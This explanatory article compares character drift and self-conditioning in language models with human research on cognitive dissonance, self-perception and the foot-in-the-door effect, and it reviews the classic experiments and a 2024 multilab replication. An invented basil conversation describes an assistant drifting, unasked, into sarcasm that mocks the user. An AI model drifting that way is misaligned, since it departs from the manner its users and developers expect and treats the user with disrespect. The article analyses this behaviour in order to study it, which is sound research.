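# Self-perception, dissonance and commitment in people, compared with character drift in language models

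## How a model's earlier replies reach its later ones

Social psychologists have long studied how people's behaviour affects their attitudes. Someone who argues for a policy they oppose may like it better afterwards, and someone who has granted a small favour may be more willing to grant a large one. Two well-known explanations are cognitive dissonance, in which people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency, and self-perception, in which people learn what they think partly by watching what they do.

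Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a pattern that looks similar to the one in people. A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and its manner can drift over a long conversation. How deep the similarity goes depends on how the model uses those earlier replies to produce the next one.

### One word at a time

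A language model is a mathematical function with fixed internal numbers called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. Engineers call this autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input.

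A chat assistant is the same procedure applied to a particular kind of document. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain, the software formats the conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model completes the Assistant's part. Each message, on either side, is a turn. Everything the model reads before it writes is its context. The probability behind each word is then

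p(next word | instructions, user turns, the model's own turns)

where the bar means "given", and the model's own turns include whatever it has already written of the current reply. Write s for the developer's standing instructions, u₁, u₂ and so on for the user's turns, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the model's. The third reply is a draw from p(a₃ | s, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃), and a₃ then moves to the right of the bar when the model writes a₄. Since the draws are random, the same question can get a plain answer one day and a joking one the next. But once the joke is on the page it stays there, and every later word depends on it.

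Only the text of the conversation passes from one turn to the next, because chatting does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to Claude as stateless, which means the programmer's software sends the full conversation with every request. Anthropic tells programmers to add each reply to that conversation unchanged. An optional feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side for a short while, which saves resending it but gives the model the same text to read. The guide also mentions that programmers can write the earlier assistant turns themselves. Researchers can therefore rewrite a model's earlier replies, which is rarely possible with a person, and many experiments on models depend on this.

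A model's context may leave out parts of the transcript. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, note that coding products such as Claude Code and Codex discard some of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and summarise early turns when space runs short. A model may therefore read an earlier answer without the reasoning that led to it.

### Character, and what counts as drift

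In pre-training, the long first phase of training, a model learns to predict text. It can then continue a document in almost anyone's voice. In post-training, developers reinforce the replies they prefer, and one voice becomes the default. A model's character, which many papers call its "persona", is the stable manner, values and attitudes it shows in its replies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character inside three models with public weights. They had each model play 275 roles (*editor*, *jester*, *ghost*), recorded its internal activity, and found that the roles differ mainly along one direction, with the default Assistant close to one end. They concluded that post-training ties models only loosely to the region near that end.

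Drift occurs when a model's character changes over the course of a conversation without anyone explicitly asking it to. A model that answers as a weary pirate because a user told it to is following an instruction, so it hasn't drifted. Lu and colleagues explicitly requested the roles for their map, but to look for drift they gave the model no role and had simulated users talk to it.

Papers measure drift from different starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, describe it as movement away from the personality the provider gave the model, while *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes it as divergence from an assigned role. A model that is told to play a pirate and slides back into polite helpfulness has therefore drifted from its role while returning to the provider's personality. Drift also need not come from the model's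 own words. *ContextEcho* (2026) found it in some of 23 models in long coding sessions, but did not test all 23 on their own transcripts.

### A conversation about basil

In an invented example, a user at turn 1 tells an assistant with no special instructions that a third basil plant has died this year, and asks what is going wrong. The message is rueful, but it asks only for gardening advice. At turn 2 the assistant explains that supermarket pots hold too many seedlings and that dividing them helps, and it adds that such plants "have the life expectancy of a cut flower". The model had no earlier reply of its own to read, so the remark comes from the user's tone, the character that training produced, and random sampling.

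At turn 3 the user writes "Ha, fair" and asks what pot to buy. This laugh affects the later replies more than anything else the user writes, though it is hardly a request for more jokes. At turn 4 the assistant recommends terracotta with a drainage hole and calls the pot without one "a very pretty swamp". The model's own replies now show a pattern of a useful answer followed by a quip, and the user's laugh is a sign that the pattern is welcome.

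At turn 5, the user asks how often to water the plant, without joking or laughing. Sent on its own, the message would most likely get a plain answer. Instead, the model replies at turn 6 that the soil should be dry to the first knuckle, "a test that calls for the advanced instrument known as a finger". The model joked about the plant at first, but now it is mocking the user. Since the user's latest message supplied only the topic, any extra sarcasm must come from earlier in the context, which contains two quips by the model and one laugh by the user.

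Nobody asked the model to be sarcastic, so turn 6 counts as mild drift. If the user had opened with "be sarcastic with me", the same reply would have been obedience. The direction of the drift is also plausible, because Lu and colleagues found "sarcastic" and "flippant" among the five traits least like the default Assistant of Llama 3.3 70B, one of their three models.

The influence of the model's replies is hard to separate from that of the user's messages, because the user's laugh at turn 3 was a reaction to the model's quip at turn 2. The model's earlier text can therefore affect turn 6 directly, because the model reads it, and indirectly, through the user's responses. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher can keep the user's three messages, replace the two quips with plain advice, have the model write turn 6 again a few hundred times, and count the sarcastic replies. The test is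 imperfect, because the user's "Ha, fair" would then answer a joke that is no longer there.

### Self-conditioning

Self-conditioning is the influence of a model's earlier output on its later output through the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the term for a finding about errors. In their task, the model reads a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it is given a word and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's past answers with fabricated ones, wrong at a rate they chose, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong.

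Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. These models were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone did not cause the decline. However, the Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before they answer, stayed equally accurate even when every past answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the text towards succeeding at the task, or that removing the old reasoning from the context may have reduced the influence of earlier turns.

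They also relate the effect to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its context without any change to its weights. A model given three worked examples produces a fourth in the same style, and a model given a history full of wrong sums produces another wrong sum. They describe the result as drift towards a personality that makes errors, but this is an analogy, since running totals have no manner or values. Separate evidence is needed to show that a trait such as sarcasm carries over from earlier replies in the same way.

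In a setting somewhat closer to ordinary chat, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies within 150 real conversations. They used a second model to flag replies that wrongly carried something over from an earlier assistant turn: a false claim, a piece of code, or a storyline or style that the user had tried to change. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%). The researchers then replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories disappeared, so length alone does not explain the carry-over. But the swap also removed the content the model could have copied. For example, a model cannot repeat a false claim about a novel when its context holds an encyclopaedia passage instead. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of authorship than it may seem.

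A user's text can have the same effect as the model's own earlier replies. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on hard multiple-choice questions after putting wrong answers into the context, either as the user's suggestions or as the assistant's earlier choices. More than three quarters of the models' wrong answers repeated one already in the context.

Some evidence suggests that the user's messages affect a model's character more than its own earlier replies do. Lu and colleagues could predict well where a reply would fall on their Assistant axis from the wording of the user's latest message alone (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction). They could predict little of how that position would differ from the previous reply's (R² of 0.10). They infer that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it stood before. If so,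 the plain question about watering should have brought the assistant most of the way back to plain answers. But a regression on user messages alone does not measure how much the model's earlier replies would add to the prediction, and, as Lu and colleagues point out, the user's messages themselves depend on the conversation so far.

### Four ideas from psychology and three views of the loop

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they hold inconsistent thoughts or act against their attitudes, which moves them to remove the inconsistency. In psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people whose inner cues are weak infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would, without needing to feel discomfort. The foot-in-the-door effect is people's tendency to agree more readily to a large request after agreeing to a small one. Commitment is being bound to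 a course of action by having chosen or declared it.

Some of these theories could describe how a model's replies enter its context and shape later replies, while others may assume something a model lacks. The foot-in-the-door effect is a regularity in behaviour, so a model could show it whatever goes on inside. Dissonance requires more than a regularity in behaviour. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) argues that GPT-4o shows a humanlike drive for consistency, but also says that a language model cannot experience the arousal and discomfort that usually go with attitude change in people. The paper also rules out active self-perception, which seems too hasty. Drawing a conclusion from a record of behaviour need not involve feeling anything, and a model has such a record in its context every time it writes. Commitment is harder to place, because a declaration stays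 in the context but it is unclear what would make it binding.

Researchers have explained the model's shift in three ways, all compatible with the formula above. Lehr and colleagues argue that the model has acquired a working imitation of the human pull towards consistency, which is sensitive even to whether the model seemed to choose the act. A second explanation is that the model's output is conditioned on whatever text came before it, and the commentary *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* argues that a slanted essay moves GPT-4o's later judgements whoever wrote it. The third is that the model infers from its context what sort of character is speaking and writes what that character would say next. Marks and colleagues develop this idea mainly for training, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*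 (2025) states it mathematically for context.

The basil conversation shows how these views differ in their predictions. Suppose the two quips had reached the model inside a user's message, as an excerpt from a gardening column. If earlier text affects later text regardless of who wrote it, turn 6 should be about as sarcastic as before. The sarcasm should shrink if the model is inferring the Assistant's character, since a columnist's jokes are poor evidence of it, or if the model is keeping consistent with its own acts, since the jokes are no longer its own. These last two views are harder to tell apart. An explicit order to be sarcastic would make the quips weak evidence of a sarcastic character and would also give the model an excuse for them, so both views predict a smaller shift once the order lapses.

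## How acting changes attitudes in people

In the early 1950s psychologists began to measure how people's opinions change after they argue for something they do not believe. Irving Janis and Bert King found that people who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved towards that view, and moved further than people who only heard such a speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Herbert Kelman offered people rewards for making a statement against their own opinion. He expected larger rewards to change more minds, but they changed fewer. His result was hard to interpret because more people had complied when the reward was large, so the groups he compared were made up of different kinds of people.

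The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed an explanation for Kelman's odd result in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarizes the reasoning and reports the theory's best-known test.

### Festinger's theory

Festinger used the word "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes, including about themselves. Two cognitions are dissonant if one, taken alone, would lead you to expect the opposite of the other, and consonant if they fit together. For example, if a student finds a task dull but tells someone it was fun, "I found it dull" is dissonant with "I said it was fun". If the student was paid to say it, knowing this is consonant with having said it, because the payment gives a reason for the words.

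The total amount of dissonance depends on both kinds of cognition. Festinger and Carlsmith write it as a function of

D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of everything that clashes with the statement and C is the sum of everything that fits with it. More important cognitions count for more. With invented weights, suppose the student's low opinion of the task counts for 4 and a small payment counts for 1. The ratio is then 4/5, or 0.8. A payment that counts for 12 brings it down to 4/16, or 0.25, although the student finds the task as dull as before.

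The student cannot take back what he said, but he can relieve the discomfort by coming to think the task was quite interesting, so that his opinion no longer clashes with his words. He can also add to C, the thoughts that fit with what he said, for instance by persuading himself that the lie served important research. The greater the dissonance, the stronger the pressure to do one or the other.

Under dissonance theory, a smaller payment for lying should change a student's attitude more, because he cannot easily explain the lie by pointing to the money. The payment still has to be large enough to persuade him to lie, since a student who refuses has nothing to explain. Dissonance is therefore greatest when the payment is just large enough to persuade him, and it falls as the payment grows. Psychologists who thought of attitudes as habits strengthened by reward expected larger payments to change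 attitudes more.

An external justification is a reason outside the person that explains an act without reference to the person's attitude. Money, an order or a threat can each be one.

### One dollar and twenty dollars

Festinger and James Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and taking them off, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch, as if this were the whole study. He then told the student, falsely, that he was comparing two groups, one that was told nothing about the tasks beforehand and one that first heard from a hired student that the tasks were enjoyable.

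The deception ended there for the control group. The experimenter told the others, falsely, that the hired student couldn't come, and offered some of them one dollar and the rest twenty dollars (worth more than two hundred today) to take his place and stay on call. The next "participant", a woman working for the researchers, said a friend had found the experiment boring. Most of the students assured her that it was very interesting.

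An interviewer who did not know which group each student was in then asked for ratings, supposedly for a survey of all the department's experiments. On an enjoyment scale from −5 to +5, the control group averaged −0.45, the one-dollar group +1.35 and the twenty-dollar group −0.05. The difference between the two paid groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03). It was about 0.7 times the standard deviation, or typical spread of individual answers, which psychologists write as d = 0.7.

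The students' willingness to take part in a similar experiment followed the same order, but their answers varied too much for the differences to be significant. Their ratings of how much they had learned, which was unrelated to the lie, hardly differed between groups.

Festinger and Carlsmith secretly taped the conversations, and raters who did not know how much each student was paid found the twenty-dollar students, if anything, slightly more persuasive. This is evidence against Janis and King's explanation, which would be that the one-dollar students put more effort into the lie and convinced themselves in the process.

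The experiment's exclusions are a weakness. The researchers dropped 11 of the 71 students, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Five had become suspicious about the payment, but three had refused the job, and two in the one-dollar group had told the woman the tasks were boring. The students who most disliked the tasks were probably the least willing to praise them, so leaving them out may have raised the one-dollar average.

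Later experiments mostly varied choice instead of pay. Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones reported in 1967 that a small payment for writing an essay changed attitudes more than a large one only when students felt free to refuse. When the researchers assigned the essay, the larger payment had more effect. The standard induced-compliance experiment since then asks students to write in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researcher either stresses that they may refuse or just tells them to begin, in which case the instruction serves as the external justification, as the twenty dollars did in the earlier experiment.

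### Bem's observer

In papers published in 1967 and 1972, Daryl Bem explained these results by self-perception instead. In his example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread may reply that he must, since he is always eating it. His wife could give the same answer from the same evidence. For Bem, this evidence includes the circumstances of an act as well as the act itself.

People's own behaviour matters as evidence of what they feel only where inner cues are weak. Someone with a bad toothache knows that it hurts without observing their own behaviour. But a student asked to rate an hour of work with spools and pegs on an eleven-point scale may have only a vague feeling about it, so he can also use what he has just told the woman in the waiting room as evidence.

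How much a student's statement shows about his opinion depends on the payment. Almost anyone might call a dull task fun for twenty dollars, but someone who says it for one dollar probably didn't mind the task much. On Bem's account, the student draws this conclusion about himself, just as a stranger would. External justification matters to Bem because it makes the statement less informative, and to Festinger because it makes the lie easier to live with.

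To test the idea, Bem played 75 undergraduates a recording about a participant in the Stanford experiment. Each undergraduate heard about either a control participant, one who had taken one dollar, or one who had taken twenty. Bem then asked them to estimate how the participant would rate the tasks.

| Average enjoyment, −5 to +5 | Control | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festinger and Carlsmith's students | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
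| Bem's observers, estimating | −1.56 | +0.52 | −1.96 |

The observers' estimates were too low throughout, but they also placed the one-dollar student well above the others. The observers had told no lie that could make them uncomfortable. Critics objected that the observers did not know the participant's initial attitude, whereas a real participant presumably knew his own. When researchers told observers this attitude, their estimates no longer matched the results.

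Bem and Keith McConnell answered this objection in 1970 with an experiment on memory. They recorded students' attitudes, had them write an essay against their position a week later, and then asked some for their present attitude and others for the attitude they had given the week before. Students who had written by choice recalled their old attitude as close to the one that comparable students now held, and seemed unaware of having changed. If people cannot recall an attitude they reported a week ago, it can hardly be a strong inner cue. Later work on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, points to the same limits of self-knowledge. The result does not rule out dissonance, though, since forgetting the old opinion would be an effective way to remove the clash.

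### Why the theories were hard to separate

Bem and Festinger both expected more attitude change when the pay was low or the choice was free, so researchers needed a case where their predictions differed to decide between them. Two teams thought the predictions would differ when people had their original attitude clearly in mind. Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen (1972) asked some students to think over their views on student control of the curriculum before writing against it. Michael Ross and Ronald Shulman (1973) reminded some students, after the essay, of what they had said a week earlier.

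Vividly reminding people of their original attitude should increase attitude change if dissonance causes it, because the reminder heightens the conflict between that attitude and their behaviour. If self-perception is the cause, the reminder should reduce the change, since people have less need to infer their attitude from what they did. Snyder and Ebbesen's results fitted self-perception better, while Ross and Shulman's supported dissonance.

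Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, argued that one could just as easily swap the two theories' predictions. Thinking an opinion through may make it harder to change, so a dissonance theorist could expect a reminder of it to reduce the shift. A self-perception theorist could expect the reminder to increase the shift, because behaviour that goes against a known attitude can be especially informative. Greenwald gives the example of a demonstrator with a pro-abortion placard. If you learn that he is a priest with a long record of opposing legal abortion, you will probably infer a stronger conviction than you would in another demonstrator with the same placard.

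Greenwald traced the problem to both camps' habit of blaming failed predictions on the procedure rather than the theory. When an experiment failed, a dissonance theorist could always say that participants had relieved their discomfort in a way nobody had measured, or that the procedure had not caused any. Greenwald recalled that researchers in the early 1960s were wise to ask one of the theory's leading spokesmen whether a procedure should create dissonance. Bem held that a mismatch between observers and participants would not count against his own theory, because the observers might have received the wrong information.

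He limited this verdict to experiments that measure what people think. He wrote that dissonance theory might still be refutable through tests of dissonance's effects on the body, and experiments on bodily tension did provide the more informative evidence.

### Looking for the discomfort

In *Dissonance and the Pill* (1974), Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students an inert pill before asking them to write essays in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus, a policy the students opposed. The researchers told some students that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and some that it would have no effect. They either stressed that the students were free to refuse to write the essay or gave them little choice. They then measured the students' support for the ban on a 31-point scale.

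Among students who expected no effect from the pill, those with a free choice supported the ban more (9.1) than those without (4.5). The difference was largest among those who expected to relax (13.4 and 4.7) and nearly absent among those who expected tension (3.4 and 3.5). Zanna and Cooper proposed that the free choice made students uneasy, and that they changed their attitude only if they connected the unease with the essay. Students who expected tension could blame the pill. Those who felt uneasy despite expecting to relax had even more reason to think something was wrong.

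This is hard to explain by self-perception alone, because a pill's label should not change what an essay reveals about its writer. But the explanation also uses Bem's idea, since the students infer the cause of their own feeling from their circumstances.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed in 1977 that dissonance theory and self-perception theory were both right, each in its own domain. They asked students which political positions they found acceptable and which they rejected, then had each student write an essay for either an acceptable or a rejected position that was not their own. Freely choosing to write the essay shifted students' attitudes in both cases. When the researchers suggested to some of the students who had chosen freely that the small soundproof booth they were writing in might be making them tense, the shift disappeared for rejected positions but not for acceptable ones. Fazio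 and colleagues concluded that dissonance explains what happens when people act against their attitudes, and self-perception explains what happens when they go somewhat beyond them.

The division fits Bem's own theory. People usually know what they reject, so the inner cue is strong, but they can easily be unsure exactly where their opinion falls within the range they accept. The division would also mean that the same shift in attitude can have different causes, depending on how far the act was from the person's starting point. However, the evidence for it is thin, with eight students in each group and ten in each of Zanna and Cooper's groups.

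Other psychologists agreed that dissonance is uncomfortable but explained the discomfort differently. In Elliot Aronson's self-consistency version, dissonance is strongest when an act clashes with what people expect of themselves, for instance that they are honest and sensible. On this view, the Stanford student who was paid a dollar is bothered more by having misled a stranger than by contradicting his own opinion of the peg task. Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory is that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, so reassurance from any source will help. Steele and Thomas Liu found in 1983 that students who had a chance to affirm an important value after writing the essay no longer changed their attitude, even though the value was unrelated to the topic. The two theories differ about people with high self-regard, who should feel more dissonance after acting badly on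 Aronson's view, because the act clashes more with what they expect of themselves, but less on Steele's, because they have more good qualities to reassure them.

### A replication in 39 laboratories

Almost all of these experiments created dissonance by giving people a free choice, and compared this with giving them an instruction. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) retested that comparison. It was a registered report, so a journal approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data. The 39 laboratories, across 19 countries and 14 languages, recruited 4,898 students.

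Vaidis and colleagues modelled their study on an experiment that Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper published in 1983. That experiment had only ten people per group and found a difference of d = 2.40, which is very large for social psychology. In two reviews that pooled many induced-compliance experiments, the average effects were 0.81 and 0.51. Vaidis and colleagues planned for enough participants to detect a difference as small as 0.20 between the free-choice and instructed groups.

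In most laboratories, students gave their opinions on several university policies at least a week before the main session. In that session, they read that a committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and wanted arguments on both sides. Two laboratories used another unpopular policy. The researchers assigned each student to one of three conditions. In the first, the experimenter told students that writing in favour of the rise was "completely up to you", asked for their agreement and had them sign a form. In the second, the experimenter simply instructed students to write in favour of the rise. In the third, students were free to refuse, but the task was to write about other topics that a future committee might look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write.

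Many older studies lacked the third condition, a group that writes about a neutral topic. Comparing students who freely chose to argue against their own view with students who were told to do so tests only the effect of choice, because both groups acted inconsistently, even if the second had an excuse. Researchers need the neutral group to measure the effect of the essay itself.

After exclusions, mostly of students who had guessed the study's purpose or were about to leave the university, 3,822 people remained in the main analysis. About 2,700 of them had also given their opinion beforehand.

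| Average answer | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, instructed | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

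Choice made no significant difference. Students who had freely agreed to write supported the policy very slightly less afterwards than those told to write (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The difference in how much their support had changed since the earlier survey was d = 0.02. Vaidis and colleagues found the same result when they averaged answers to four questions about the policy, and when they left out students who refused to write or argued the wrong side. They also found no significant variation between laboratories.

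Writing the essay shifted attitudes modestly. Students who freely wrote for the policy ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote on a neutral topic (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34), and they had changed more since the first survey (d = 0.31). The neutral group had also moved by about half a point, so the contrary essay accounts for only about half of the change among students who wrote for the policy. Those students still firmly opposed it, averaging 2.60 on a nine-point scale.

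### Did the instructed students feel free?

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have long defended dissonance theory, objected that the comparison was too weak. The instructed students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, they too would have experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes, so the theory would predict similar results in both groups.

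Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They collected ratings of freedom from 61 earlier studies and agreed that their own instructed group had felt freer than such groups usually do. But in nine studies the instructed students had felt even freer, and the researchers who ran those studies still took the results as support for dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues also pointed out that dissonance theorists disagree on whether attitude change grows steadily with freedom or begins at some threshold.

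The objection is strongest if attitude change requires only a low level of perceived freedom, which the instructed students may already have passed. If attitude change instead rose steadily with perceived freedom, the groups' attitudes should have differed, because the procedure made a large difference to how free students felt (d = 0.77). The results are consistent with at most a very small difference in attitudes. Sleegers and colleagues concede that consent forms stress freedom more than they did in the 1980s, and that their data cannot rule out that the instructed students already felt free enough.

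*From the illusion of choice to actual control*, a reanalysis by Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), seems to favour the critics. They set aside the experimental groups and looked at how free each student reported feeling. Among students who had written against their view, only those who reported high freedom brought their attitudes into line with the essay. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this was an unplanned test of a correlation. Students who strongly oppose higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade, even if the feeling of freedom has no effect on attitudes. In the neutral group, students who felt freer changed less, and it is unclear why dissonance would produce that. The original comparison is better evidence because random assignment protects it from this kind of confounding.

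The critics also suggested that face masks and worry about COVID-19 had given students another explanation for their unease, as the pill did for Zanna and Cooper's students, and that a filler task beforehand had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if students had attributed their unease to the wrong cause, the effect of the essay should also have disappeared. They added that if a short filler task can abolish dissonance, it is hard to see when dissonance would occur in ordinary life, where people are nearly always busy with something.

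Their strongest argument is that the earlier studies were too small to detect a typical effect reliably. They examined 104 studies that used an essay and varied choice, and found that the earlier ones had a median of 13.5 people per condition. None of those had registered its plans in advance. With a typical effect for social psychology (d = 0.43), a researcher needs 86 people per group for an 80% chance of a significant result, and no earlier study had that many. With 14 per group, the chance is roughly one in five. Studies this small should often fail to find an effect, but most of the published ones report success, so some of the failures probably went unpublished. The same doubt applies to the studies with the pill and the soundproof booth, which have never been tested on the scale of the replication.

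Harmon-Jones and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that failed replications often come from poor laboratory methods. *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods*, a reply on the blog Replication Index, argues that if small details can destroy an effect, the original experiments should often have failed too. Another group has registered a plan to reanalyse the replication data by culture. In *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, they predict that free choice will matter more in individualistic countries and to people who see themselves as independent of others. The reanalysis could reveal an effect of choice that the overall average hides, but results did not vary significantly between laboratories, so there is little reason to expect a large one.

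### What could explain the shift that remains

If choice really makes no difference, that is a bigger problem for later versions of dissonance theory, which made free choice essential, than for Festinger's original, which started from inconsistency. Both groups who wrote for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the neutral group, as his theory predicts. But the students who felt worst ended up least favourable to the policy, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that writing the essay changed attitudes by causing discomfort. They are cautious about this because students who had already changed their minds may have remembered less discomfort.

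Vaidis and colleagues think the discomfort also counts against self-perception theory. That seems too strong, because Bem could accept that arguing against your own view is unpleasant and deny only that the unpleasantness changes your mind. The missing effect of choice is a more serious problem for him. An essay written on instruction is weaker evidence of its author's attitude than one written freely, so it should change the author's view of their own attitude less. Edward Jones and Victor Harris found in 1967 that observers read some sincerity even into essays whose writers had no choice. That could explain why instructed students shifted at all, but the observers still gave more weight to freely written essays, whereas the students in 2024 showed no effect of choice.

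Janis and King's older explanation does not have this difficulty. Students who spend five minutes looking for reasons to raise tuition fees may find one or two they had not considered, whether or not they were told they could refuse. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out, and it predicts the pattern they found, a small shift after the contrary essay that was the same with or without a choice. It does not predict the discomfort, but it can explain the shift without it. This matters for the comparison with language models because Lehr and colleagues treat GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice in a similar essay task as a sign of humanlike consistency, but people did not show that sensitivity in the largest experiment.

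## Small requests, larger requests and staying the course

Experiments on induced compliance measure people's attitudes after they have acted, while another line of research, which began in the 1960s, looks at what they do next. Its best-known finding is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A change of attitude could explain the effect, but so could a feeling of obligation or the wish to look consistent.

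### Soap and billboards

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first two experiments in 1966, and Dolinski (2016) describes both in detail in *Techniques of Social Influence*. In one, the researchers telephoned housewives and asked whether a few men from a consumers' organisation could come into their homes and list all their household products. Among women who had answered a few questions about soap some days before, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

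Familiarity with the caller does not by itself explain why these women accepted the visit more often. Freedman and Fraser gave a third group of women only information about the organisation in the earlier call, and 28% of them later accepted the visit. A fourth group agreed to answer the soap questions but never heard them, because the caller said he was only signing people up, and 33% of them accepted. Neither figure was significantly above 22%. It is less clear whether the women had to answer the questions or only agree to, since the groups were too small to separate 33% from 53% with confidence.

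In the other experiment, the large request was to put up a big safe-driving billboard in the front garden. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked some of the homeowners for a small favour, which varied in task and topic.

| Small request, two weeks earlier | Agreed to the billboard |
|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0% of 25 |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8% of 23 |
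| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% of 21 |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% of 19 |
| None | 16.7% of 24 |

Nine of the 19 people who were first asked to sign a petition about California's beauty later agreed to the billboard, compared with four of the 24 who had received no earlier request. The petition and the billboard differed in topic, task and requester. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who grants a favour may come to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Bem published his general theory of self-perception a year later.

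### How large the effect is

Later reviews found a much smaller effect than these figures suggest. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the first fifteen years of research in 1983, nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. Dillard and colleagues (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only r = 0.17 even under the best conditions, equivalent to about 58% of people agreeing instead of 41%. The correlation in Freedman and Fraser's soap experiment was about 0.32. Dillard and colleagues also found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as a charity, and that the delay between the requests makes no difference.

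A newer estimate is similar. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined experiments on whether a good act affects later behaviour. In foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, the small initial request raised later helping by 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), or r of about 0.21.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in two countries. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either. Compliance fell over the decade, so by 2013 few people may have been willing to accept the large request, whether or not a small one came first.

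### Burger's six processes

Suppose a student signs a petition for the homeless and later gets a call asking for help with a food drive. Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, argued in a 1999 review that a small request like the petition sets off several processes at once. Some make people more likely to grant the larger request and others make them less likely, so the result depends on the balance between them.

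Self-perception would lead her to conclude from her signature that she is a helpful person. The desire for consistency is different, because she may dislike contradicting her earlier conduct whatever she thinks it reveals about her. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier findings that a strong preference for consistency can strengthen the effect. Commitment ties her to the cause or the course of action, so it should matter most when the food drive continues what the petition began. Attribution is her explanation of why she signed, and if she signed for money, her signature is weak evidence of her character.

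Conformity can help or hurt the requester. If the student learns that most people refused to sign, she is less likely to help with the food drive. Reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom, makes refusal more likely. If two requests in quick succession look like a trick, she may refuse for that reason alone.

The review explains why results vary so much, but a theory that includes opposing effects can explain almost any result after the fact. Experiments that change one process at a time are more informative, and most of them have been about self-perception.

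### Do people conclude that they are helpful?

Burger and Caldwell (2003) measured the self-image that should change according to the theory, in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*. Dolinski (2009) describes the procedure in *People in a freezer*. A student arrived to fill in questionnaires alongside another participant, who secretly worked for the researchers. While the experimenter was out of the room, this confederate asked the student to support an appeal on behalf of homeless people. The experimenter then returned with the questionnaires, which included an altruism scale. A few days later, someone else telephoned the student to ask for help with a food drive.

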